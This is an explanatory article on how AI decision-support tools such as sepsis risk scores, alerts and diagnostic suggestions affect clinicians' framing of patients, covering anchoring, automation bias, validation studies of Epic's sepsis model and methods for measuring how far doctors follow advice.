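# How AI decision-support tools shape the way clinicians see their patients

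## Risk scores, decision-support tools and how clinicians form a picture of a patient

A decision-support tool is software that gives a clinician information or advice about a particular patient. Some are decades old and do a sum that a doctor could do on paper. Others run neural networks over scans or write prose. A tool's inputs are the data it works from, and its output is whatever it shows the clinician, which may be a number, a category, an alert, a marked image or text. The output doesn't include anything else the clinician knows about the patient, such as how ill he looks or how many stairs lead up to his flat.

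There is decent evidence that decision-support tools help. *Automation complacency* (Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of more than 100 controlled trials in which computerised decision support improved both the care it targeted and patients' outcomes. But a clinician decides how to use a tool's output, and that output can change what she asks about, examines and takes seriously, for better or worse. Understanding this influence requires some knowledge of what the tools are and how doctors reason without them.

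### Six kinds of tool

- A risk score estimates the chance of one defined outcome within a defined time, from a fixed set of inputs. QRISK3, which general practitioners in Britain use, gives a person's chance of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years from age, blood pressure, cholesterol, smoking and a number of existing diagnoses.
- An alert draws attention to a possible problem, often by interrupting. Electronic prescribing systems show one when a doctor orders a drug that clashes with another drug the patient takes.
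- An image reader marks or classifies something in a picture. During a colonoscopy, software can highlight possible growths on the screen while the doctor moves the camera through the bowel.
- A diagnostic suggestion names a disease. Many electrocardiogram machines print a reading next to the heart tracing, such as "atrial fibrillation", an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke.
- A record summary condenses a patient's notes. Stanford Medicine's ChatEHR does this on request inside the hospital's own record system.
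- A chat assistant answers typed questions. OpenEvidence, an American service for clinicians, replies with answers drawn from the medical literature.

The kinds overlap in practice, since a hospital can set an alert to fire whenever a risk score passes some threshold.

In 2024, 71% of American hospitals reported using predictive AI inside the electronic health record, up from 66% a year earlier. About nine in ten of those used it to forecast how inpatients would fare. Use was much more common among hospitals that belong to a larger system (86%) than among independent ones (37%). Generative AI, which can write text, came later. Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* reports that 31.5% of hospitals had it in the record system in 2024 and a further 24.7% planned to add it within a year. Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in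 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* gives a newer figure of 75% of health systems using at least one AI application. That figure deserves less weight because it comes from a market-research firm's poll of executives at 120 systems and counts any system with a single AI application of any sort.

For individual doctors, the best recent source is the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which is based on self-reports from 1,692 physicians. Its summary gives current use as over 80%, but the detailed results show that this total (81%) includes the 9% who were unsure what their practice offers. 72% said they use AI for at least one task in their practice, up from 38% in 2023. The most common use was summarising research and standards of care (39%), while 28% used AI to summarise patients' charts and 17% to assist with diagnosis.

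Chat assistants have grown fastest. Anupam Jena of Harvard and colleagues studied OpenEvidence's usage data and found 355 monthly users in January 2024 and 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. Clinical decisions, mostly about treatment and management, accounted for 51.9% of queries, and diagnosis accounted for 13.9%. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* adds that OpenEvidence supplied the data and that three of the company's employees are co-authors, though it did not fund the work. About 70% of surgeons' queries were on non-surgical topics. If other doctors do the same, they often consult the assistant on topics where they are least equipped to spot a bad answer. Jena is clear that the study, which counts questions, does not show how the answers affect patients.

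### From a patient's story to a diagnosis

In the classic account of diagnosis, the doctor gathers facts, forms hypotheses, and gathers more facts to test them. Arthur Elstein, Lee Shulman and Sarah Sprafka described this cycle in *Medical Problem Solving* (1978), and psychologists call it the hypothetico-deductive model. In *Clinical problem solving and diagnostic decision making* (2002), Elstein and Schwarz look back on that research as an attempt to describe how expert physicians reason, in order to improve teaching.

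The model did not last as an explanation of expertise. According to Monteiro and Norman (2013), in *Diagnostic Reasoning*, researchers in the 1980s abandoned the idea that experts owe their skill to a special way of thinking. Later work, reviewed in *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research*, attributed expertise to what experts know and how they store it, whether as typical pictures of a disease, as scripts, or as memories of earlier patients. The model's steps are still a useful outline of diagnostic reasoning, and many teachers of medicine use the version in Bowen (2006), *Educational Strategies to Promote Clinical Diagnostic Reasoning*.

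In Bowen's version, the doctor first gathers information from the patient's history, the physical examination and any tests. Early on, she summarizes the case in abstract terms, usually in one sentence, which Bowen calls a "problem representation". This brings possible diagnoses to mind, and she compares the case with the "illness script" for each, meaning her stored knowledge of who gets the disease, what goes wrong in the body and what results. The script for gout describes a man over 40, perhaps one who drinks or takes diuretics, with uric acid crystals in a joint and sudden, recurring pain there. When only one script fits, she settles on that diagnosis and stops looking.

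These steps don't always happen in this order. An expert often compares scripts while still taking the history, and uses her next question to try to tell two of them apart. This is why *Diagnostic reasoning in internal medicine* advises doctors to form the sentence as early as they can. Selective questioning is part of the skill, since no doctor can ask everything. Nendaz (2002), in *Promoting diagnostic problem representation*, contrasts the selective questioning of experienced doctors with the head-to-toe data collection that students learn. However, a poor sentence formed early steers all the questions after it.

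Bowen illustrates this with an invented patient. A 54-year-old man wakes in the night with the worst pain he has ever had. It is in one knee, which is now swollen. He had similar attacks two years ago and nine months ago, with no trouble in between. Two trainee doctors, a novice and an expert, see him separately. The novice reports that the man's knee pain began last night, describes a red, swollen, tender joint, and mentions that this has happened twice before. Bowen sums up the expert's view as the "acute onset of a recurrent, painful, monoarticular process" (one affecting a single joint) in an otherwise healthy middle-aged man.

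When asked for a cause, the novice suggests infection, new rheumatoid arthritis, Lyme disease and possibly osteoarthritis. The expert says gout, and argues against the others because the man looks well, he has no wound through which bacteria could enter, and his other joints are normal. In ordinary practice, the two descriptions would lead to different tests. "Knee pain since last night" might lead to an X-ray and blood tests for Lyme antibodies and rheumatoid factor, while "recurrent attacks in a single joint" suggests drawing fluid from the knee and looking for crystals under a microscope. The same fluid can be cultured for bacteria.

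Both trainees knew the crucial fact that the patient had had two earlier attacks. The novice reported them, then proposed a *new* onset of rheumatoid arthritis. A moment later he described the attacks as "a history of knee pain", which made him think of a chronic disease. He had passed on the information without using it in his reasoning. A record of what a clinician saw or wrote down is therefore weak evidence of what she considered relevant.

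The case is a teaching device, and Bowen concedes that many of her ideas about teaching still needed testing. She adds that clinicians may form the sentence without being aware of it and rarely say it aloud, so a teacher has to infer it from how the trainee presents the case. Anyone who wants to know whether software has changed a doctor's view of a patient must likewise infer that view from the doctor's questions and test orders.

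### Names for what goes wrong

A clinician's *framing* of a patient is her working account of who he is, what the problem is and which facts are relevant to it. The one-sentence representation is central to the framing, which also includes things like how much she trusts his story. The term is neutral, since every clinician frames every patient. The remaining terms describe ways the framing, or the resulting decision, can go wrong.

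Suppose a tool had flagged a high risk of joint infection in the man with the knee problem before anyone spoke to him. *Anchoring* occurs when an early piece of information sways a later judgement. Having seen the flag, the doctor puts the chance of infection higher than she would have on the same history and examination without it. A remark from the nurse at the front desk could have the same effect. *Premature closure* means accepting a diagnosis before testing the alternatives, as when the doctor decides on infection and never asks about earlier attacks. The two often occur together, but a doctor can also settle too early on her own first guess, and an anchored doctor can keep asking questions and correct herself.

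*Automation bias* concerns automated advice in particular. Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, whose definition *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes, described it as the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". They divided the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, in which a person follows automated advice that is wrong, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. The doctor commits an error of commission if the man has gout and she admits him for intravenous antibiotics because of the flag. She would commit an error of omission if his knee were infected and she sent him home because no flag appeared. van Zyl (2026), in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, adds the condition that in an error of commission the clinician already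 has information that contradicts the advice.

The concept of automation bias comes from aviation. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had people perform a simulated flight task with or without a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended decisions. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the participants were 80 student volunteers, half of them with the aid, and those who had only their instruments did better. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, compared responses to the same events with and without the aid. It attributed the omission errors to having the aid rather than to a general tendency to slacken, but people with the aid did modestly better on the events where it worked properly. Students in a simulator are very different from clinicians on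 a ward, but the same mix of benefit and harm appears in medicine. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, correct alerts cut participants' prescribing errors by 58.8% and incorrect ones raised them by 86.6%. *Black Box Warning* recounts a study of electrocardiograms in which clinicians accepted a mistaken computer reading of atrial fibrillation in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to drugs that the patient did not need.

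Some writers add *automation complacency*, the tendency to monitor a system less closely when it usually works. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* says the danger is greatest when the tool has generally been reliable, the user is handling several tasks and the shift is nearly over.

*Overreliance* means following a tool's output when it is wrong or does not apply to the case, and *underreliance* means disregarding output that is right and does apply. Automation bias is a tendency that can cause overreliance, but it is not the only cause. A doctor with four minutes per patient may follow bad advice simply because she has no time to check it. Both labels can be applied only once the right answer is known. A doctor who follows a tool that is right 95 times in 100 will sometimes make a mistake as a result, but that alone does not make following it a bad policy.

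Underreliance gets less attention. A likely example comes from Copenhagen, where a machine-learning system monitored emergency calls and alerted the dispatcher when it classified a call as a cardiac arrest. Hildt (2025) recounts in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* that the system recognised more arrests than dispatchers did on recorded calls, and did so sooner. In a randomised trial on live calls, however, dispatchers who received its alerts did not recognise significantly more arrests than those who worked alone. They seem to have disregarded the alerts, though nobody has established why. The system gave no reasons for its alerts, and a fairly large share were false, so some of the disregard may have been sensible.

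### Adding a fact or replacing the picture

These terms classify errors after they happen. The more basic question is when a tool's output adds a fact to the clinician's picture of the patient and when it replaces that picture.

A framing normally develops by addition. *How case representations of medical students change during case processing* describes a first representation that new information modifies and enriches until the case is complete. A software flag for infection can add to a doctor's framing in this way. She thinks "recurrent attacks in one knee, and the software flags infection", checks for fever and sends the joint fluid for culture as well as for crystals. If the flag instead replaces her framing, her sentence becomes "probable infected knee", and the two earlier attacks drop out, much as they did for the novice. Replacement can be an improvement. The novice's own picture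 was poor, and a tool that supplied a better one would have helped his patient. Replacement becomes a problem when the discarded picture contained information the tool had no access to.

Janhonen and colleagues similarly distinguish decision support from "decision substitution". Their example is an algorithm for planning hospital discharge, which may clear a patient who cannot walk on level ground to go home with physiotherapy, although his building has stairs at the entrance and inside. The recommendation might be valid on the data in the record. They argue that a tool is substituting for the clinician's decision, whatever its vendor calls it, if no clinician could assess the factors behind its recommendation in a reasonable time.

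This is an argument rather than an experimental result, and it probably overstates the role of opacity. A nurse who knows about the stairs at the patient's home can reject the discharge plan without understanding the algorithm, just as a doctor can check the heart tracing against the printed diagnosis. Even a fully transparent score would not help the nurse if she had stopped asking where the patient lives.

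## What a risk score measures and what it leaves out

How much a risk score should change a clinician's view of a patient depends on how much about the patient it takes into account. This can be worked out in some detail because people chose every part of the score, from its inputs to the threshold where the screen turns from green to amber.

In an invented example, a 79-year-old woman is in hospital after a fall. A score built from vital signs and laboratory values gives her a 4% chance of developing sepsis in the next 24 hours, and the screen shows a green "low risk" label. Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs, and it can kill within days. That afternoon, the woman's daughter tells a nurse that her mother is confused and wasn't yesterday. Confusion is not one of the score's inputs, so the score stays at 4%.

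### From the patient to a green label

A risk score can use many inputs. The Epic Sepsis Model comes with the record system that the American company Epic sells to hospitals, and it may be the most widely used machine-learning tool in health care. Its second version uses age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nurses' assessments, medicines, procedures and earlier use of care (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*). But it uses only what staff have recorded in those fields. At the hospitals in that study, a blank for oxygen delivery counted as room air, which is usually right but is wrong for a patient on oxygen whose nurse hasn't charted it yet.

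Epic advises hospitals to disregard any sepsis score from the first hour if no blood count has come back. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, found that 30% of hospital stays with sepsis at the University of Michigan fell within this period. The absence of an alert during that hour therefore doesn't rule out sepsis.

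Someone must also decide what counts as sepsis, since no single test can diagnose it. A common research definition, Sepsis-3, requires failing organs and a suspected infection, which researchers usually infer from an order for cultures and antibiotics. Dutta and colleagues compared one model's scores with three established definitions, under which 2.9%, 2.0% and 1.2% of the same 198,494 hospital visits involved sepsis. The recorded onset can also come later than a doctor would want to act. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of seven hours before the Sepsis-3 onset.

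A reader can easily take "low sepsis risk" to mean "low risk". The woman in the example fell, and she may be bleeding slowly inside her skull. A perfectly accurate sepsis score would stay green while she got worse.

Another mistake is to misread the score's time window. A 4% chance over 24 hours is not the same as a 4% chance over a two-week stay, and an alert doesn't necessarily mean the patient is about to fall ill. In the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied in 2026, patients went on to develop sepsis in 13% to 26% of the stays the tool flagged, but sepsis followed within four hours of only 2% to 4% of individual high scores.

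A probability also describes a group of earlier patients. Epic built the first version of its model from more than 400,000 patient encounters in three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. In a hospital with sicker patients, the same readings may go with a higher risk. *New clinical prediction model for early recognition of sepsis* describes a Dutch score for general practice that researchers later tried on patients at a teaching hospital. The score still ranked these patients well by risk, but its percentages were too low, and sepsis was 1.4 to 1.5 times as common as predicted.

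Many scores run from 0 to 100 but aren't percentages. Dutta and colleagues warn that an Epic score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports that 14.5% of the stays that reached a score of 25 at three hospitals involved sepsis. The scale also doesn't carry over between hospitals. To catch 60% of cases, one of the four health systems in Wong's study needed a threshold of 14 and another needed 37.

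Each hospital chooses that threshold for itself, trading off missed cases against false alarms. Tuttle and colleagues found that, with the threshold at 25, the tool missed 38% of sepsis cases. A patient below the threshold still had only a 1.5% chance of sepsis, but mostly because sepsis was rare, affecting 3.3% of all patients.

Converting the score to a colour discards most of the remaining information. If green covers everything below 5%, the woman at 4% looks the same as a patient at 0.1%, while a man at 5.1% is labelled amber. The nurse who hears about the confusion can't tell from the colour that the woman is already close to the threshold.

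### Adding what the daughter noticed

The confusion is new evidence, and clinicians can combine it with the score using a standard method. *Diagnostic tests performance indices* describes how to convert the probability into odds, multiply by a likelihood ratio, and convert the result back into a probability. The likelihood ratio compares how common a finding is in people with the disease and in people without it.

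A probability of 4% is the same as odds of 4 to 96. Suppose confusion has a likelihood ratio of 6 among patients with the woman's readings. The odds become 24 to 96, which is a probability of 24 out of 120, or 20%. At that level most doctors would want to examine her and probably take blood cultures. If the ratio is only 1.5, the odds become 6 to 96, a probability of about 6%.

These two ratios correspond to different situations on the ward. Among 1,000 patients whose inputs match hers exactly, the score implies that 40 will develop sepsis and 960 will not. Suppose 30% of the 40, or 12 people, are newly confused. If the inputs give no other reason for confusion, perhaps 5% of the 960, or 48 people, are confused too. Sepsis then accounts for 12 of the 60 confused patients, or 20%. But if the shared readings include low oxygen and low sodium, which can cause confusion without any infection,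 perhaps 20% of the 960, or 192 people, are confused. Sepsis then accounts for only 12 of 204, or about 6%.

This is why the ratio must be *conditional* on the inputs. In *Improving prediction models with new markers*, the formula for adding a new marker m to a model with predictors x₁ to xₚ is:

likelihood ratio = f(m | x₁, …, xₚ, disease) / f(m | x₁, …, xₚ, no disease)

Here f is how probable the marker is, given everything after the vertical bar. The paper's example is cancer, but the same logic applies to sepsis. A textbook ratio usually leaves out the x's. It compares all patients who have the disease with all who don't, so part of its strength may come from low oxygen or a fast pulse, which the score already includes. Using that ratio here would count the same evidence twice. The conditional ratio can also be larger than the textbook one, because a finding can be more informative in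 a patient whose readings look normal.

To estimate it, researchers need a set of patients for whom they have both the inputs and the extra finding. *The predictive value of variables measurable in the ambulance* comes close to this, with data on 551 ambulance patients who had suspected infections. Sepsis was found in 49% of those with acute altered mental status and 29% of the rest. The odds ratio was 2.4, or 1.8 after the researchers adjusted for other findings linked to sepsis. The likelihood ratio is a different measure, and for confusion it is only about 1.4 by their counts, even before adjustment, because more than half of the patients without sepsis were also confused. Confusion might be more informative on a ward where fewer patients have it, but a ratio of 6 is a high estimate.

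How much a symptom overlaps with a score depends on what the score already contains. *Systemic symptoms as markers for severity in sepsis* reports an odds ratio of 4.4 between altered mental status and severe sepsis, which fell only to 4.1 after adjustment for age and sex, so those two factors evidently explained little of the association. A doctor at the bedside will rarely have such a figure, but she can ask whether the patient's readings would already lead her to expect confusion.

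This arithmetic leaves out everything else that might be wrong. Even if 20% of the 60 confused patients develop sepsis, something else is making the other 48 confused. The score puts everyone without sepsis into a single group, from people who are nearly ready to go home to people having a stroke. Even if the woman's confusion only raises her chance of sepsis from 4% to 6%, it may still be the most important fact about her, because it makes a bleed in the skull more likely, and a doctor who only updated the sepsis figure would miss that.

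One could add confusion to the score's inputs, or put a label next to the score saying that confusion isn't included. But an extra input can cause more false alarms. *Modified SIRS Criteria for Patients ≥ 65 Years* tested a version of an old sepsis checklist that added altered mental status and changed the heart-rate rule for people on certain heart drugs. The share of septic patients who met the criteria rose from 97.7% to 98.9%, but the share of patients without sepsis whom the checklist correctly ruled out fell from 20.5% to 14.1%. Software that reads free text, like the triage model in *Sepsis Prediction at Emergency Department Triage Using Natural Language Processing*, could in principle pick up a report like the daughter's, but only if somebody typed it in.

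### When the clinician's own suspicion comes back as a score

The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model appeared in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They measured its accuracy with the AUROC, which is the chance that a random patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a random patient who doesn't. A coin toss gives 0.5 and a perfect score gives 1. Epic's model scored 0.63, substantially worse than the company had reported. It sent alerts on 18% of stays but still missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 7% of the patients with sepsis had been flagged by the tool but not treated promptly with antibiotics.

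The disagreement came partly from how sepsis was defined. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but the company had identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered imprecise.

A later Michigan study of 77,582 hospital stays, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), found that the model performed much worse when only its earlier scores were counted. The AUROC was 0.87 with every score up to discharge, but 0.62 with only the scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, no better than chance, when the researchers also removed every score that came after a clinician had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test that doctors often order when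 they suspect sepsis). In 85% of the stays with sepsis, clinicians had placed one of these orders before the patient met the criteria.

That first version counted antibiotics among its inputs, so a doctor who suspected sepsis and prescribed them could raise the score herself. If she then took the high score as independent support, she would be counting her own suspicion twice. This is the same error as using a ratio of 6 for the confusion when the readings already reflect most of it.

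The model's reliance on clinicians' suspicion probably doesn't explain the whole fall in its AUROC from 0.62 to 0.47. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used no doctors' orders, and its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Any model will predict less accurately early in a hospital stay, when there is less information. Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, was cautious in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), saying her team suspected that some of the data encoded clinicians' suspicion.

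The problem extends beyond Epic. In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) trained models on 42.9 million admissions using basic patient and provider details and the list of what the hospital charged for on the first day. The data included whether a blood test was done but not its result. The models still predicted deaths in hospital with an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.95 for a published model that used full records. Much of the predictive information apparently came from what doctors had chosen to do.

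A risk score can mislead a doctor even when the model is accurate on average. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe a clinician who orders a test because she fears a serious condition, then rules it out when the result is normal. A model that has learned from test orders may still rate the patient as high risk because she ordered the test, and she may start looking for a danger when the score only reflects her earlier worry.

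### The second version of Epic's model

In 2022, Epic released a new version that hospitals can retrain on their own patients. According to Wong and colleagues' 2026 study, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025, while more than 100 still used the first version. The findings from Michigan therefore remain relevant to many patients.

Three evaluations from 2026 give the new version much better marks, at least when each hospital stay counts once:

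| Evaluation | Setting | AUROC, one score per stay | AUROC, every score | Flagged stays with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues (2026) | Four health systems, tuned to each | 0.82–0.92 | 0.75–0.86, within 4 hours | 13–26%, catching 60% of cases |
| Dutta and colleagues | Nine hospitals, trained locally | 0.89 | 0.84, within 8 hours | 11%, catching 82% of cases |
| Tuttle and colleagues | Three hospitals, not tuned | 0.86 | 0.62, within 8 hours | 14.5%, catching 62% of cases |

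Wong and colleagues also ran both versions on the same patients, and the new one did better at every site. It seems to depend much less on clinicians' suspicions. When they compared it with the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures, the AUROC fell only to between 0.80 and 0.90. In the cases it caught, the alert came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order, depending on the site. Dutta and colleagues found no loss under Sepsis-3 when they used only scores from before a blood culture or antibiotics, but the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first lactate order. The score may still partly reflect clinicians' suspicions, or the patients left in that comparison may have been harder to tell apart.

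In a preprint, Tuttle and colleagues object to counting one score per stay. For patients with sepsis, their own per-stay analysis used the highest score from the eight hours before onset. For everyone else, it used the highest score from the entire stay, which was usually short and left few chances for a false alarm. They argue that this method makes the tool look better than it is and doesn't reflect how doctors experience alerts, which is one at a time. When they counted each alert separately, they found 24 false alerts for every true one.

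Hospitals often silence further alerts for some hours after one fires. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated this with an eight-hour silence, the AUROC dropped to 0.53. They think early false alarms in patients who later developed sepsis had blocked useful later alerts. The hospitals in the study had not tuned the model, so the results may understate what a tuned version can do, but how a hospital sets up its alerts clearly affects what the clinician learns.

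### Cost in place of need

Even a tuned sepsis model learns from a proxy for sepsis. Sepsis-3 depends on someone having ordered cultures and antibiotics, so a patient whose infection nobody suspected is recorded as not having sepsis. If doctors regularly overlook sepsis in patients whose only symptom is confusion, a model trained on their records will learn to score such patients as low risk. Alerts can also change which patients are labeled as having sepsis, by prompting the orders that define a case. Wong and colleagues raise this possibility in their 2026 study, though the rate of sepsis at their sites stayed in line with earlier years after the new version was introduced.

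The best-known example of a bad stand-in, or *proxy outcome*, is from a commercial algorithm that health systems used to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. The algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, compared Black and White patients with the same score and found that the Black patients were considerably sicker, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. Because of unequal access to care, less was spent on Black patients, so the algorithm predicted lower costs for them than for equally ill White patients. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

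The algorithm predicted costs, and the error was to assume that patients who would cost little needed little care. Testing how well it predicted costs could not have shown whether it measured need, and a clinician who saw only a risk score could not have spotted the error. Scores for opioid misuse or suicide risk raise the same doubt, because the recorded outcome can differ greatly from what the clinician wants to know.

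### Where scores do better than judgement

Clinicians overlook things too, and a narrow score can outperform them at the task it was built for. *A novel digital health approach to improving global pediatric sepsis care* describes a model that used data from wearable devices on children in Bangladesh. The model detected 83% of advanced sepsis, compared with 76% for the clinicians' recorded diagnoses, with the same rate of false alarms. It also made its first diagnosis about two hours sooner. Some of that advantage may come from the devices, which measure continuously, while doctors see patients only during visits.

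Halamka and Cerrato argued in *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022) that two studies from that period suggested sepsis algorithms were ready for routine use. The newer results for Epic's model make that more plausible than it looked after the 2021 Michigan study. But an earlier alert helps only if someone acts on it in time, and Wong and colleagues did not design their 2026 evaluation to measure deaths.

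Another argument for scores in general is that they give the same reading the same weight every time. A doctor's weighting shifts with how tired she is and what happened to her last patient, which adds error but no information. Scores should help most when several readings are each slightly off. A busy doctor who sees a pulse of 102, a mild fever and a small fall in kidney function hours apart might not worry, but a formula adds them up whenever it runs, and Epic's runs every 15 minutes for every patient in the hospital.

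This is a good reason to start from the 4% instead of a hunch, and then adjust it for what the daughter said. But consistency also means that a flaw like the one Obermeyer and colleagues found recurs in every patient it affects. Two doctors who misjudge a patient, by contrast, will often do so in different ways, so one may catch the other's mistake.

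## How an output seen first pulls the clinician's judgement

A clinician can reasonably start from a score of 4% and adjust it for new information, as long as the adjustment is big enough. Anchoring tends to make it too small. In the 1970s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described how people stay too close to a starting value, even when it is irrelevant.

A correct calculation gives the same result whatever order the evidence comes in, so a doctor who sees the 4% and then hears about the woman's confusion should reach the same estimate as one who hears about the confusion first. If doctors judge the same case differently depending on what they saw first, at least one group is wrong, though the difference alone doesn't show which.

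Anchoring could work in several ways. A doctor may adjust her estimate step by step and stop at the first figure that seems plausible. She may read ambiguous signs as fitting the answer she already has. Or she may skip the test that would have contradicted that answer, and so see no evidence against it. She can do any of these without being careless. Bach, Nørgaard and colleagues (2023), in *If I Had All the Time in the World*, cite an argument that anchoring reflects a rational use of limited time and mental effort.

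### A diagnosis typed at the front desk

Some of the best evidence from real patients doesn't involve a decision-support tool. *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023) analysed 108,019 visits to the emergency departments of the US Department of Veterans Affairs between 2011 and 2018. All the patients had previously diagnosed heart failure and came in short of breath. Heart failure often causes breathlessness, but so does a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs that can kill.

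Before the doctor saw the patient, a triage nurse typed a short reason for the visit. Most entries gave only the symptom, but 4.1% also mentioned heart failure. Doctors tested 8.8% of the patients whose entry mentioned heart failure for an embolism, compared with 13.4% of the others, and those tests came 15.5 minutes later on average. They also more often ordered the blood tests that help identify a flare-up of heart failure (78.0% against 71.1%). These figures compare visits to the same doctor and adjust for age, earlier clots, cancer, recent surgery, a fast pulse and several other factors.

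Doctors would have been right to test patients less for embolism if nurses wrote "heart failure" for those who looked like typical cases of it. Ly and colleagues therefore checked how many patients received a diagnosis of embolism within 30 days. The rates were almost the same, at 1.2% with the mention of heart failure and 1.1% without. But doctors made the diagnosis during the visit in 0.08% of patients with the mention and 0.23% of those without. This suggests that clots were about equally common in both groups, but that doctors took longer to find them when the nurse had mentioned heart failure.

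The finding about delayed diagnosis rests on very few cases. About 4,400 visits had an entry mentioning heart failure, and the unadjusted rate implies that doctors diagnosed an embolism during the visit in about two of them. At the rate for the other visits, there would have been about eleven. The 30-day comparison is also imprecise enough that the true rate of embolism could be about a fifth lower in the group with the mention. That would justify somewhat less testing, though perhaps not a third less.

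Ly and colleagues could not rule out another explanation. A patient who tells the nurse "it's my heart again" probably tells the doctor the same thing, so the doctor may be anchoring on the patient's account instead of the nurse's entry. The nurse may also have seen something missing from the data, such as swollen legs. The data also do not show whether the delays harmed anyone, and Ly and colleagues think anchoring accounts for only a small part of delayed diagnosis overall.

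Even so, a few typed words seem to be associated with a substantial change in what doctors test for. Ly and colleagues suggest giving doctors the patient's symptoms at this stage instead of a specific diagnosis. A tool that names a likely disease before the consultation does the opposite, so its designers need a way to measure how strongly it influences doctors' judgement.

### Measuring the pull

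The usual measure is the *weight of advice*, which is the share of the distance towards the advice that a person moves:

weight of advice = (final judgement − initial judgement) / (advice − initial judgement)

Suppose a doctor puts the chance of an embolism at 20%. A tool then shows 60%, and she settles on 40%. Her weight of advice is (40 − 20) / (60 − 20), or 0.5. A value of 0 means she kept her own estimate, and 1 means she adopted the tool's. A negative value means she moved away from the tool's figure.

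The formula works badly when the doctor's first estimate is close to the tool's. If she says 59%, sees 60% and settles on 62%, her weight of advice is 3, although she moved only three percentage points. If she and the tool agree exactly, the formula divides by zero. Researchers often cut off values below 0 or above 1, which makes the data easier to analyse but can distort the average.

Shifting towards the tool's advice can make a doctor's estimate more accurate. If the doctor and the tool are equally accurate and make unrelated mistakes, the average of their estimates will usually be more accurate than either one alone, so the best weight to give the advice is 0.5. If their mistakes are still unrelated but the doctor is typically off by 20 points and the tool by 10, the best weight is 20² / (20² + 10²), or 0.8. A doctor who then moves only 30% of the way towards the advice is sticking too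 closely to her own estimate.

People tend to move too little towards advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people moved about 30% of the way on average. In a study of general practitioners who estimated cancer risk with AI, the figure was about 54%. We can't tell whether 54% was too much without knowing how accurate the doctors and the software were. It would be too much if the software's estimate partly reflected the doctors' own suspicions, as the first Epic sepsis model's scores apparently did.

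In ordinary work, the tool's output is often on the screen from the start and the doctor never records an initial judgement. Researchers can then use a regression, which is based on the same formula rearranged:

final judgement = (1 − weight) × initial judgement + weight × advice

In place of the missing initial judgement, they use an estimate that the same doctor made without help on another occasion. They fit the equation to many cases at once and let the two weights vary separately:

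final judgement = a + b₁ × unaided estimate + b₂ × advice + error

Here b₂ serves as the weight of advice.

If there is no unaided estimate, researchers can compare doctors who saw the advice with doctors who didn't. In a randomised study, *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, 70.2% of the diagnoses from doctors who received an AI's list were also on that list, compared with 55.1% in the control group. The AI's effect was therefore about 15 percentage points, which the first group's figure alone could not have shown. The effect also held in cases where the list was wrong.

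### Pathologists against the clock

Rosbach and colleagues used the regression method with 28 pathology experts, most of whom had over 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Pathologists normally do this by eye, because counting takes too long, and they often disagree. At least two weeks later, the experts judged the same images again, this time with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had a time limit of ten seconds per image for half of the images.

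The AI was a working system that was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In the regression of the experts' second estimates, their own earlier estimates had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had a weight of 0.44. The AI's weight was 0.41 when the experts had no time limit and 0.48 when they had a ten-second limit.

These weights probably overstate the pull. An expert who sees the same slide twice rarely gives exactly the same number, so her first estimate is only a rough guide to her second. The AI's estimate is another rough guide, because it comes from the same slide. A regression would therefore give the AI some weight even if the expert had never seen its answer. To separate the two effects, Rosbach and colleagues would have needed a group that repeated the task without the AI.

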